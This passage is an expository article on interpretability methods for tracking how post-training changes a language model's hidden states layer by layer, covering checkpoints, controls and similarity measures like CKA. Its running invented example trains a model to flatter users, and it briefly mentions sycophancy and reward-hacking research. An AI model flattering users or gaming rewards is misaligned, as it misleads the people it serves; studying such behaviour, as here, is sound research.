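# Layer-by-layer analysis of how post-training changes a language model's behaviour

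## What happens inside a model during post-training, and what researchers track

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pre-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not yet been trained to answer questions or carry out requests. Post-training teaches it to do both, and also shapes its tone, its refusals and how it works through long problems.

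Anyone can see how post-training changes a model's behaviour by talking to it before and after, and researchers use layer-by-layer analysis to look for those changes inside the model. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers run the same prompts through several checkpoints, then record and compare the vectors that pass through each layer. This requires full access to the weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and may not apply to larger commercial systems.

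### How a token passes through the layers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, first turns each token into a vector, often of several thousand numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on one token at a time. Each part takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. This running sum is the residual stream, an idea introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The value of the sum after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

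Write $h_t^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of one token after layer $l$ in checkpoint $t$, with $t=0$ for the model before the training in question began. If $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds, then

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}.$$

After the last layer, the model converts the state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it writes next.

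The addition has a consequence that matters for everything measured later. Subtract the starting model's state from the checkpoint's state, on the same prompt, and (leaving aside any change in the initial token vectors) the difference is a sum over all the layers so far:

$$h_t^{(l)} - h_0^{(l)} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left[ \left(a_t^{(k)} - a_0^{(k)}\right) + \left(m_t^{(k)} - m_0^{(k)}\right) \right].$$

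The state at layer 20 can change even if training never changed layer 20's weights. A change made at layer 5 remains in the sum, and layer 20 also receives a different input, so its own output may change. These changes can accumulate with depth, or cancel if a later layer subtracts what an earlier one added.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model to predict the next token, using pairs of a request and a target response. Special markers separate the request from the response. The training loss counts only the response tokens (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*).

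Preference optimisation starts from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, a response that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. The older method first trains a separate reward model to predict these judgements. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then has the language model write responses and shifts it, in deliberately small steps, towards those that the reward model scores highly. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the same gap under a frozen reference copy of the model.

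Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to score a model's answers, for example by checking whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way of changing the weights that any of these methods can use. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of the roughly 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would train. It also lets a researcher choose which layers can change.

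Many developers run SFT, then preference optimisation, then RLVR, though some apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The open Tülu 3 models include a checkpoint from each of the three stages. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used these checkpoints to track unwanted habits learned from SFT data. The later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not eliminate them. Comparing only the base model with the finished one would not show which stage introduced or changed a habit.

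### Layers, training steps and tokens

Papers in this field use the word "trajectory" for three things. It can mean how a state changes across the layers of a single model, from input to output. It can mean how the state at a fixed layer, for a fixed prompt, changes across training checkpoints. It can also mean the path that the states at one layer trace from token to token through a text.

A single paper may describe more than one kind of trajectory. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a "J-shaped trajectory" of weight changes, plotted against layer depth. It also computes a curvature by taking the differences between the states of neighbouring tokens at one layer and averaging the angle between successive differences. This second trajectory runs across tokens, which the subscript $t$ in the formula counts. In *Tracking Representation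 Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026), a trajectory is a sequence of checkpoints.

To study how post-training changes a model, researchers need to track differences across both layers and training time. The natural way to record both is a layer-by-checkpoint map, a table with one measurement for each layer at each checkpoint. In the invented example below, a developer fine-tunes a 24-layer model for 800 steps on conversations in which the assistant flatters the user. Each number is a layer's drift, which is how far its hidden states have moved from those of the starting model on the same prompts. A drift of 0 means that they have not moved.

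| Layer | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

In the row for layer 18, drift hardly changes in the first 100 steps, jumps from 0.02 to 0.09 over the next 100, and hardly changes after step 400. Layer 24 is still changing when training stops. In the column for step 800, drift grows with depth, from almost zero at layer 6 to 0.24 at the top layer.

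Researchers can also measure a layer's onset, the first step at which it reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the onset is step 100 for layer 24, step 200 for layer 18 and step 400 for layer 12, while layer 6 never reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, layers 24 and 18 each reach it one checkpoint later, and layers 12 and 6 never do. Because changing the threshold changes the onset even when the model is the same, an onset means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

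*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) includes a real map of this kind, covering layers 7, 13 and 22 at every 400th step up to step 1,600. Each cell gives the layer's similarity to the original model, so a lower number means more change. Similarity is computed on sparse features that a separate network extracts from the states. On a language-inference task, layer 22 falls from 0.740 at step 400 to 0.602 at step 1,600, while layer 7 falls only from 0.909 to 0.883.

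### Four questions that are easy to confuse

It is tempting to look at the invented table and conclude that the flattery lives in layer 24. The table doesn't support that. It records movement, and movement answers only one of the questions a researcher might have about the flattery:

- Where did the hidden states move? Drift answers this.
- Where can one read the behaviour? That is, from which layers can a simple classifier, usually a linear probe, tell that the model is about to flatter?
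- Which layers cause it? To find out, someone has to intervene, for example by copying states or weights from one checkpoint into another and seeing whether the flattery comes along.
- When did it arise? This takes a series of checkpoints and a threshold, and the date may differ between the model's answers, a probe and the drift.

Layer 24 might have changed most because it converts a result the model had already computed by layer 12 into words. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch between how much a layer changes and how much it matters. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They then estimated how much each internal connection mattered to the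 task, using a fast approximation of the effect of corrupting it, and kept the 400 most important. These connections were in a limited set of layers. Hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network, and attention patterns changed most in layers that often were not the important ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly correlated with its causal relevance.

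This is good evidence against inferring causes from a drift map, though some mismatch between drift and importance is expected. The importance scores measure what the fine-tuned model uses to do the task, including components unchanged since pre-training. A layer can therefore score high without contributing to the difference between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models.

In models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues also found the largest changes in the final layers, but training only the top fifth of layers did poorly in their tests. When they trained OLMo2-7B with LoRA on a single intermediate fifth of its layers, it solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% with LoRA on every layer. Knowing where training works best doesn't, however, identify the layers that produce a behaviour in a model that has already been trained.

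### The BERT studies

The expectation that fine-tuning mostly changes upper layers goes back to work on BERT, a model that produces representations of text for tasks such as classification and does not write answers. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT separately on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), finding the answer to a question in a passage (the SQuAD dataset), and identifying the grammatical links between words (dependency parsing).

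To compare a layer before and after, they took 5,000 tokens, computed how similar the tokens' states were to one another in each model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means that the tokens keep the same arrangement. The layers near the input barely changed on any task. For MNLI, even the second-to-last layer scored 0.84. For SQuAD, the correlation stayed high up to layer 7 and then dropped steeply. Parsing was an exception because its changes began around layers 4 and 5, but later summaries of this work tend to report only that "the top layers change".

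Merchant and colleagues also tested which layers needed to change. They froze the lower layers during fine-tuning and raised the number of frozen layers until performance suffered. MNLI accuracy held up unless they also froze the last two layers, while SQuAD needed more than three layers unfrozen. These were roughly the layers they had already seen change. They also used probes to check whether BERT had lost grammatical information, and mostly found losses of 0.5 to 2 points, not far from the 0.7-point difference between repeated fine-tuning runs. The changes inside the model were much larger on text like the training data than on ordinary Wikipedia sentences, so how much change a study finds depends partly on its choice of prompts.

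In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, an early analysis by both layer and checkpoint, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) compared each layer with its original version throughout fine-tuning. They measured the distances between groups of examples that share a label. Upper layers again changed more, but even there the distances kept a correlation above 0.5 with the original ones. Fine-tuning pushed the groups apart while largely preserving their relative positions.

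Merchant and colleagues suggest that change is concentrated in the top layers because the training signal weakens on its way down from the output. The accumulation in the residual stream would also make changes larger near the top. Neither study settles the question, and both concern small models trained on one narrow labelled task at a time, which is quite different from today's post-training.

### Why outputs are not enough

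A model's internal states can change during post-training even when its measured behaviour does not, so testing outputs alone can miss changes. Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with LoRA on conversations meant to teach helpful or harmless behaviour, and recorded the models' internal states on 750 fixed prompts at five layers throughout training. They analysed these states with persistent homology, which describes the clusters and loops in a cloud of points at every scale of distance. Three of the models showed no visible change in behaviour by the usual measure, refusing about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout, but the arrangement of their internal states changed early in training and then settled.

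The model's outputs were changing too, although the refusal rate was too coarse to show it. The same team found this by comparing the probabilities that successive checkpoints assigned to the next token. The internal change peaked no later than the shift in these probabilities, and in several cases slightly earlier. In principle, fine-tuning could also change a model internally without the change showing in its outputs. *TuCo* (2025), which proposes a measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a given response, points out that it is easy to construct cases where fine-tuning substantially alters the intermediate states but a comparison of final states misses it.

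The reverse is also reported, where behaviour changes a lot but internal states change only a little. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) calls this a recurring theme of the literature but notes that its own data do not test it. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) cautiously suggests something similar for DPO, which may often modify behaviour while preserving more of the inherited structure than SFT does. How small the internal change appears depends on what is measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the raw hidden states kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 to the originals throughout training, which alone would suggest that almost nothing had changed, but the similarity of the sparse features fell as low as 0.557.

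When a model gets worse at something, it may have lost the information it needs, or it may still hold the information and answer wrongly. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during GRPO training on code. The prompt pairs names with tasks, and the model has to recall the task that belongs to one name. With ten pairs, the model's accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps. A probe trained afresh at each checkpoint to find the right answer in the hidden states showed no detectable trend, which suggests that the model kept the information but did not use it. However, in another part of the paper, the score of a probe retrained in the same way across GRPO steps fell from 0.864 to 0.792, and Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that failing to detect a trend does not prove that the information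 stayed constant.

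## Choosing checkpoints, prompts and controls

Before filling in a layer-by-checkpoint map, a researcher has to choose which checkpoints to compare, which text to run through them and which token's hidden state to keep. A poor choice can produce a convincing map of differences caused by something other than post-training, such as a change of prompt format.

### Models whose developers release each stage

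Much of this work uses OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, open model families from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 publishes the base model and checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran their name-and-task recall test on all four OLMo-2-7B checkpoints. The base model failed 194 of 400 trials, the SFT model 58, the DPO model 49 and the finished model 48. Nearly all the improvement came with SFT, but this doesn't show that SFT is the better method for teaching recall, because each stage has its own data and length, and DPO started from a model with few failures left to fix.

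Most finished chat models are trained with several post-training methods. Zhao and colleagues surveyed nine open families and judged only OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B suitable for studying SFT alone. Their survey table wrongly describes the finished OLMo-2-Instruct as pure SFT. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) re-ran Ai2's recipe from the published code, applying SFT, then DPO, then two rounds of RLVR. Zhao and colleagues report using the SFT checkpoints, so the error may not affect their measurements, but anyone who relied on the table and downloaded the Instruct model would attribute the effects of all three methods to SFT.

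An unpublished recipe also limits what researchers can reproduce. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measures how well a model notices a concept that researchers have added to its hidden states. DPO on 5,000 examples from Ai2's open data raised the score of the OLMo-3.1-32B SFT model from −11.5% to +14.4% at the best setting. The same approach on the Gemma 3 27B base model reached only +4.6%, against +38.2% for Google's official instruct model. The paper suggests that Google used further stages or data. (The Gemma run also skipped SFT, so the two cases are not exact counterparts.)

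OLMo 3's post-training stages do not form a single chain. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that, for the 7B models, Ai2 started Instruct SFT from the Think-SFT checkpoint, which had already trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces. The RL-Zero models start directly from the base model. Subtracting the base model from Instruct-SFT therefore gives the combined effect of two rounds of SFT, one that adds reasoning traces and one that removes them. Isolating the second round requires comparing Instruct-SFT with Think-SFT. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) made that comparison. Its measure of how well a model's explanations predict its behaviour rose over post-training as a whole, but fell from Think-SFT to Instruct-SFT.

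The labels "base" and "final" need checking too. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the final OLMo 3 model is Instruct at 7B and Think at 32B. At 7B, a truth probe's error was 0.151 after the first stage of pre-training and 0.111 in the released base model. Using the earlier checkpoint as the base would therefore credit post-training with an improvement that happened before post-training began.

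### Spacing the checkpoints

Released checkpoints may be too far apart to show when a change happened. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used all the available checkpoints for OLMo2-7B-Instruct, which were the finished model and one checkpoint every 60 steps from step 60 to step 360. Finer spacing usually requires repeating the training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* did this for OLMo 2, changing Ai2's SFT and DPO scripts to keep the intermediate checkpoints.

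How closely to space checkpoints depends on the training method and on what the researcher measures. In small LoRA fine-tuning runs, Malhotra and colleagues found that internal change peaked between steps 5 and 20, so a first checkpoint at step 50 would have missed the peak. Reinforcement learning can be slower. *PRISM* (2026) followed the weights of two model families through 960 steps and found most of the total movement in the first 200 to 400. Over the same runs, the share of weights that had moved by more than 1% kept growing, from about 1.5% at step 20 to 5–6% at the end, which suggests that changes were still spreading to more weights after most of the total movement was over.

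Two studies of sparse features also report different patterns of change during reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the average strength of each feature over 13 GRPO checkpoints and found smooth, gradual change. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) ranked features by importance and found that many entered or left the top 50 between consecutive checkpoints, while the top features in an SFT run settled early. The results may be compatible, since small changes in strength can reorder a ranking when many features are nearly tied. Either way, a checkpoint schedule that suits SFT may include too few checkpoints late in a reinforcement learning run.

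A reasonable plan is to save checkpoints often at the start and less often afterwards, then use a first pass that needs little compute to decide which ones to examine closely. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) did something similar for pre-training. It plotted task accuracy alongside the correlation between middle-layer states at every pair of checkpoints, and used the two plots to choose the critical checkpoints.

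Uneven spacing has a cost, because a longer gap leaves more time for change. Layer 24 in the invented flattery example, whose drift rose from 0 to 0.24 over 800 steps, shows the effect:

| Interval | Increase in drift | Increase per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 100 to 200 | 0.06 | 0.060 |
| 200 to 400 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 400 to 800 | 0.06 | 0.015 |

A plot of the middle column would show steady change with a slight peak between steps 200 and 400. The right-hand column shows that change was fastest earlier and then slowed to a quarter of that rate.

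Dividing the distance between neighbouring checkpoints by the number of steps does not fully correct for uneven spacing. If a state moves at random, its distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it might move 5 units in 25 steps but only 10 in 100. The rate would then appear to halve from 0.2 to 0.1 units per step, even though the movement had not slowed down. Repeating the analysis on a subset of evenly spaced checkpoints is a safer way to test whether the pattern holds.

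Published checkpoints can also be mislabelled copies of one another. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints contained duplicate weights, which would look like a period with no change. When two runs differ in length, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends comparing them at the same step and never simply at the end of each run.

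### Fixed text or the model's own

A fixed diagnostic set is a collection of texts that every checkpoint processes unchanged, so any difference in the hidden states comes from the weights. If the researcher instead records the states while each checkpoint writes its own answers, the text changes as well. A model trained to write long bulleted answers will then have different average states partly because it is processing bullet points.

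The two effects can be separated. Let $P_t$ be the distribution of text that checkpoint $t$ writes, and $h_t(x)$ its hidden state on text $x$ at one layer. The total change is

$$E_{x\sim P_t}[h_t(x)] - E_{x\sim P_0}[h_0(x)] = E_{x\sim P_t}[h_t(x)-h_0(x)] + \left(E_{x\sim P_t}[h_0(x)] - E_{x\sim P_0}[h_0(x)]\right).$$

The first term on the right is the change in the model, on the same text. The bracketed term is the change in the text, measured with the starting model. To estimate both, a researcher runs each model on its own text and on the other's. Suppose that the average position along some concept direction comes out like this:

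| | Text from the starting model | Text from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Trained model | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The total change is 2.0, from 1.0 to 3.0. By the formula, 0.5 comes from the model (3.0 − 2.5) and 1.5 from the text (2.5 − 1.0), so most of what looked like internal change was a change in what the model writes. The model's share is 0.4 when measured on the starting model's text instead.

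If a set of fixed text contains only prompts, it will also miss behaviour that shows up only halfway through a long answer. Including fixed answers helps, but they may become less and less like anything the trained model would write. The BERT results suggest that a diagnostic set should include both ordinary sentences and text like the training data. Verma adds a batch of neutral prompts unrelated to the training task, and advises reporting their number, source and length. Work on reward hacking, covered later, needs a diagnostic set aimed at that behaviour.

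### The chat template

Chat models are trained on text in a chat template, which uses special markers to open and close each speaker's turn. A base model has seen few or none of these markers. If both models process the templated prompt, some of the difference between them reflects the base model's unfamiliarity with the markers. If each model gets its usual format, their inputs differ. Either way, a researcher can mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of post-training.

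The usual remedy is to match the phrasing as closely as possible. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) had to do this in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* when they compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct version. In their main experiments the user says "I believe the answer is (B)", which relies on "I" meaning the user, a convention they attribute to post-training. For the base model they wrote a plain passage containing "The answer is (B)", then re-ran the instruct model with that wording inside its chat template.

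This matches the wording, but the template still differs. It would help to also run the instruct model on the plain passage with no template. Comparing its results with and without the template would show how much the format matters on its own. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses a similar check on OLMo 3's Think models, which normally reason at length before they answer. It inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the response, so that the same weights answer without reasoning first.

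Inputs also have to match token for token. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* compared log-probabilities across models using identical token IDs in the same positions.

### Which token to keep

A text of 256 tokens has 256 hidden states at each layer, and most studies keep one of them or an average.

The last prompt token is the usual choice for studying what the model is about to do, because its state can depend on the whole prompt but not on the answer. With a chat template, this token is often the same marker for every prompt, so differences in its state don't come from the token itself. However, the model's later behaviour may not be determined at this point. For example, if the model flatters the user in the fourth paragraph of its answer, the cause may arise only in the third.

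The state at the last answer token can draw on everything the model wrote, so it suits questions about the whole answer. But a classifier may just pick up the answer's wording. The last token is also often a full stop or an end marker, and if the answer was cut off at a length limit, it could be any token.

Averaging over tokens avoids picking a position, but it dilutes effects that appear at only a few tokens. If a behaviour shifts the state by $\delta$ at $k$ tokens out of $T$, the average moves by $k\delta/T$, so a shift at 4 tokens out of 256 shrinks to one sixty-fourth of its size. Malhotra and colleagues saw differences between training objectives at the final token, and these weakened when they averaged over just the last 16 tokens. Zhao and colleagues kept every token for 100 texts per dataset and one average per text for 1,000.

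### Controls

A classifier can score well even when its inputs are unrelated to the labels. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, it may find a coincidental pattern that fits, and if one label is more common than the others, it can beat chance by favouring that label. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure shows what score to expect when the inputs and labels are unrelated. Chen and colleagues did this 20 times and used the average score as their baseline.

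Shuffling doesn't catch a classifier that relies on vocabulary, for example one that identifies harmful requests by the word "bomb". *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists three standard checks for this: keeping the words in the test set out of the training set, testing on paraphrases, and swapping words so that they point to the wrong answer. The paper uses none of these and instead holds out whole grammatical constructions, which it describes as stricter.

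Random directions serve as a control in experiments that change a model's hidden states, because adding any large enough vector will disturb the model and may change its answers by accident. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the hidden states towards the answer that a probe had found. At the last pre-training checkpoint, this corrected 174 of 271 wrong answers, while a random push of equal size corrected 21. At step 1,000, the probe's direction did no better than the random one, correcting 3 of 324 wrong answers compared with 5.

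Random vectors can be too weak a control, though. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and hidden states vary along far fewer than 4,096 directions. A direction fitted to shuffled labels is a stricter control because it is derived from the hidden states themselves.

Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives somewhat different results. Comparing models trained with several seeds shows how much of a pattern is specific to one run, which running more prompts through a single model cannot show. Public checkpoints usually come from one run per model, so Ravulapalli and Chadha's post-training comparisons use one seed per family.

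The most informative control may be a second training run, with the same starting model, number of steps and learning rate, on data that do not teach the behaviour, because any fine-tuning moves the hidden states. Malhotra and colleagues could not distinguish helpful, harmless and mixed training during the early burst of change, so a burst in a run that trains flattery would be weak evidence about flattery. If layer 18 drifts by 0.13 in the flattery run and by 0.11 in a run on ordinary conversations, most of the distance is probably generic. The directions of drift need comparing as well, since two runs can move the hidden states equally far in different directions. For reinforcement learning, the equivalent control is a run with random rewards. GRPO still updates the weights, because some answers in each group score above average by luck, but the rewards contain no information about which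 answers are good.

### Storage and running time

The amount of data depends mostly on how many tokens the researcher keeps. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 prompts, 20 checkpoints and 2 bytes per number, one token per prompt takes

$$32 \times 4096 \times 1000 \times 20 \times 2 \approx 5.2 \text{ billion bytes},$$

or about 5.2 GB. Keeping 256 tokens per prompt takes about 1.3 TB. The checkpoints themselves are also large. At 2 bytes per weight, 20 full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take 280 GB, far more than the one-token states, although LoRA checkpoints are much smaller.

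Zhao and colleagues considered it infeasible to store every state, so they computed their measurements as the model produced the states. But trying a new measurement later means running the models again. A compromise is to store only the states from a few layers and positions. Five layers and eight tokens per prompt would take about 6.6 GB in the example above.

Running existing checkpoints takes little compute compared with other language-model research. Each of Chen and colleagues' jobs took at most four hours on one 48 GB graphics card, and Ravulapalli and Chadha spent more time downloading weights than computing. Measuring during training adds overhead to the run itself. Verma reports an overhead of about 9% for a full reinforcement-learning experiment, with output drift on neutral text measured every 25 to 50 steps and hidden-state drift at each checkpoint. That figure comes from one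 project using one or a few GPUs, and saving a checkpoint every five steps would add more overhead.

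## Measuring how far each layer's states move

Running the same prompts through two checkpoints gives two sets of vectors for each layer. A researcher then needs a number for how much the sets differ, like the drift values in the flattery example. There are several ways to calculate this number, and a layer that looks unchanged by one measure can look thoroughly rearranged by another.

### Four common measures

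Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ prompts, where row $x_i$ is the starting model's hidden state at some layer. Let $Y$ hold the checkpoint's states $y_i$ for the same prompts at the same layer.

Mean shift is the distance between the two average states:

$$\|\bar{y} - \bar{x}\|.$$

The mean shift shows movement that all the prompts share. If the states for half the prompts move one way and the rest move the opposite way, the movements cancel and the mean shift can be zero. The mean shift also depends on the scale of the states, which usually grows with depth, so a shift of 5 might be large at layer 3 and small at layer 30. Dividing the shift by the average length of the starting model's states at the same layer makes layers easier to compare.

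Cosine similarity compares each prompt's state with its own earlier version and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}.$$

A cosine of 1 means that the states point the same way as before, and 0 means that they have turned through a right angle. Changes in length do not affect the cosine. If all the states in a layer share a large common component, the cosines can stay near 1 even when the smaller parts that distinguish one prompt from another change.

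Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the prompts are arranged relative to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. For each model, subtract the average state, take the dot product between every pair of prompts, and put the results in a table. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Writing $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ for the states with their averages removed, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries,

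$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|\tilde{Y}^\top \tilde{X}\|_F^2}{\|\tilde{X}^\top \tilde{X}\|_F \, \|\tilde{Y}^\top \tilde{Y}\|_F}.$$

CKA stays the same if all the states rotate together, grow by the same factor or move by the same vector. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the first two properties because networks trained from different random starting weights need not use the same axes. But a checkpoint inherits its axes from the starting model, and its later layers read the state along those axes. Rotating the states would scramble the output unless training also rotated the weights that read them. CKA can therefore miss a real change between the starting model and the checkpoint.

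Effective rank describes one model at a time. It estimates how many directions the states spread over. If $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the table of states (which give the spread along each independent direction) and $p_j = \sigma_j^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\right).$$

States spread equally over ten directions have an effective rank of 10, and states that all lie along one line have an effective rank of 1. Effective rank doesn't depend on which directions the states occupy, so two checkpoints could have the same effective rank even if their states occupy entirely different directions.

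### A worked example with four points

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and four prompts have the states (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the starting model. Their average is zero. The table shows the value of each measure after some simple changes.

| Change | Mean shift | Average cosine | CKA | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Rotate all points by 90 degrees | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
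| Add (3, 4) to all points | 5.0 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Add (3, 4) to the last two points only | 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 1.37 |
| Shrink the second coordinate to a tenth | 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Double both coordinates | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.65 |

If a transformation rotates every state by 90 degrees, the cosine between each state's old and new versions is 0, but CKA stays at 1 because the states keep their arrangement relative to one another.

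Adding one vector to every state also leaves CKA at 1, because CKA subtracts the average before comparing the states. Only the mean shift gives the length of the added vector. The average cosine drops too, but mainly because these states are short. If a state had length 100 and the added vector had length 5 at right angles to it, the cosine would still be 0.999. The effective rank falls because the formula above uses the raw states, and the new average adds a strong common direction. If the average were removed first, the effective rank would stay at 1.65.

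This matters for post-training because training might well push every state in the same direction, for instance one that makes all replies more polite. A researcher using only CKA would conclude that the states had not changed.

Applying the same shift to only two of the four points lowers CKA to 0.27. Shrinking the second coordinate nearly removes the difference between the last two prompts, and only the effective rank shows this clearly. The doubling changes none of the measures.

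### Doubts about CKA

CKA is popular in layer-by-layer work, and researchers have criticised it on several grounds.

Unrelated data do not score 0. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two random tables. If both have $n$ rows and $d$ columns, it simplifies to

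$$\frac{d}{d+n+1}.$$

For 200 prompts and 8,192 dimensions, this gives 0.976. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, got the same value when they compared two sets of random numbers of that size. The inflation comes from the dot product of each prompt with itself. In high dimensions, these entries are much larger than the rest in any model, so the two tables match on them automatically. When Tang and colleagues used debiased CKA, which leaves these entries out, their score fell to 0.001.

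The formula assumes that states vary equally in every direction. Real hidden states don't, so the inflation should usually be smaller in practice, but it can still be severe. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports an uncorrected CKA of 0.98 between blocks of an untrained GPT-2 Small and blocks of a trained GPT-2 Large.

Even with the correction, unrelated language models get high similarity scores. Tang and colleagues took the base and instruct versions of seven models and compared their states at layer 18 on 200 questions. The average debiased CKA was 0.801 between a base model and its own instruct version, and 0.646 between unrelated models. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored higher with an unrelated 7-billion-parameter model (0.685) than with its own instruct version (0.674). A CKA of 0.65 therefore doesn't mean that post-training left 65% of a model unchanged.

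*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) estimates the floor for a particular set of states by shuffling the rows of one table, so that the prompts no longer correspond, and recomputing the score many times. It uses a high value from these shuffled scores as a threshold $\tau$. Scores below $\tau$ count as 0, and a score $s$ above it can be rescaled to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, which keeps 1 at 1. With a threshold of 0.80, a fall in CKA from 0.98 to 0.94 becomes a fall from 0.90 to 0.70, which looks much more serious.

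A few examples can also dominate the CKA score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving part of a dataset, even a single point, far enough in one direction can lower CKA drastically. When they tried this on the states of an image classifier, CKA dropped to almost 0, even though the same linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered states with over 90% accuracy.

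Davari and colleagues then trained the classifier to produce CKA maps of their choosing, including one shaped like a Christmas tree, while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy started at 85.9% and never fell below 85.3%. They accept that many of these alterations may never occur in ordinary training, but they recommend using CKA alongside other measures.

Something similar is possible in language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes models that were trained to have low CKA with one another but still produced very similar outputs. These cases were constructed deliberately, but safety training could produce a milder one naturally if it moves only the states for harmful prompts. The CKA score would then depend heavily on how many harmful prompts the researcher put in the diagnostic set.

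CKA also gives little weight to directions along which the states vary slightly. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA's response to a change in one direction grows with the square of the variance in that direction. This is why shrinking the second coordinate in the four-point example barely lowered the score. A behaviour that depends on a low-variance direction could change while CKA stays close to 1.

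"CKA" can refer to several calculations. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that these variants give different results on the same data. For example, some report an angle instead of a score, so 0.98 and 0.94 become about 11 and 20 degrees. A paper should state which version it used and whether it applied the correction.

### What supervised fine-tuning does at each depth

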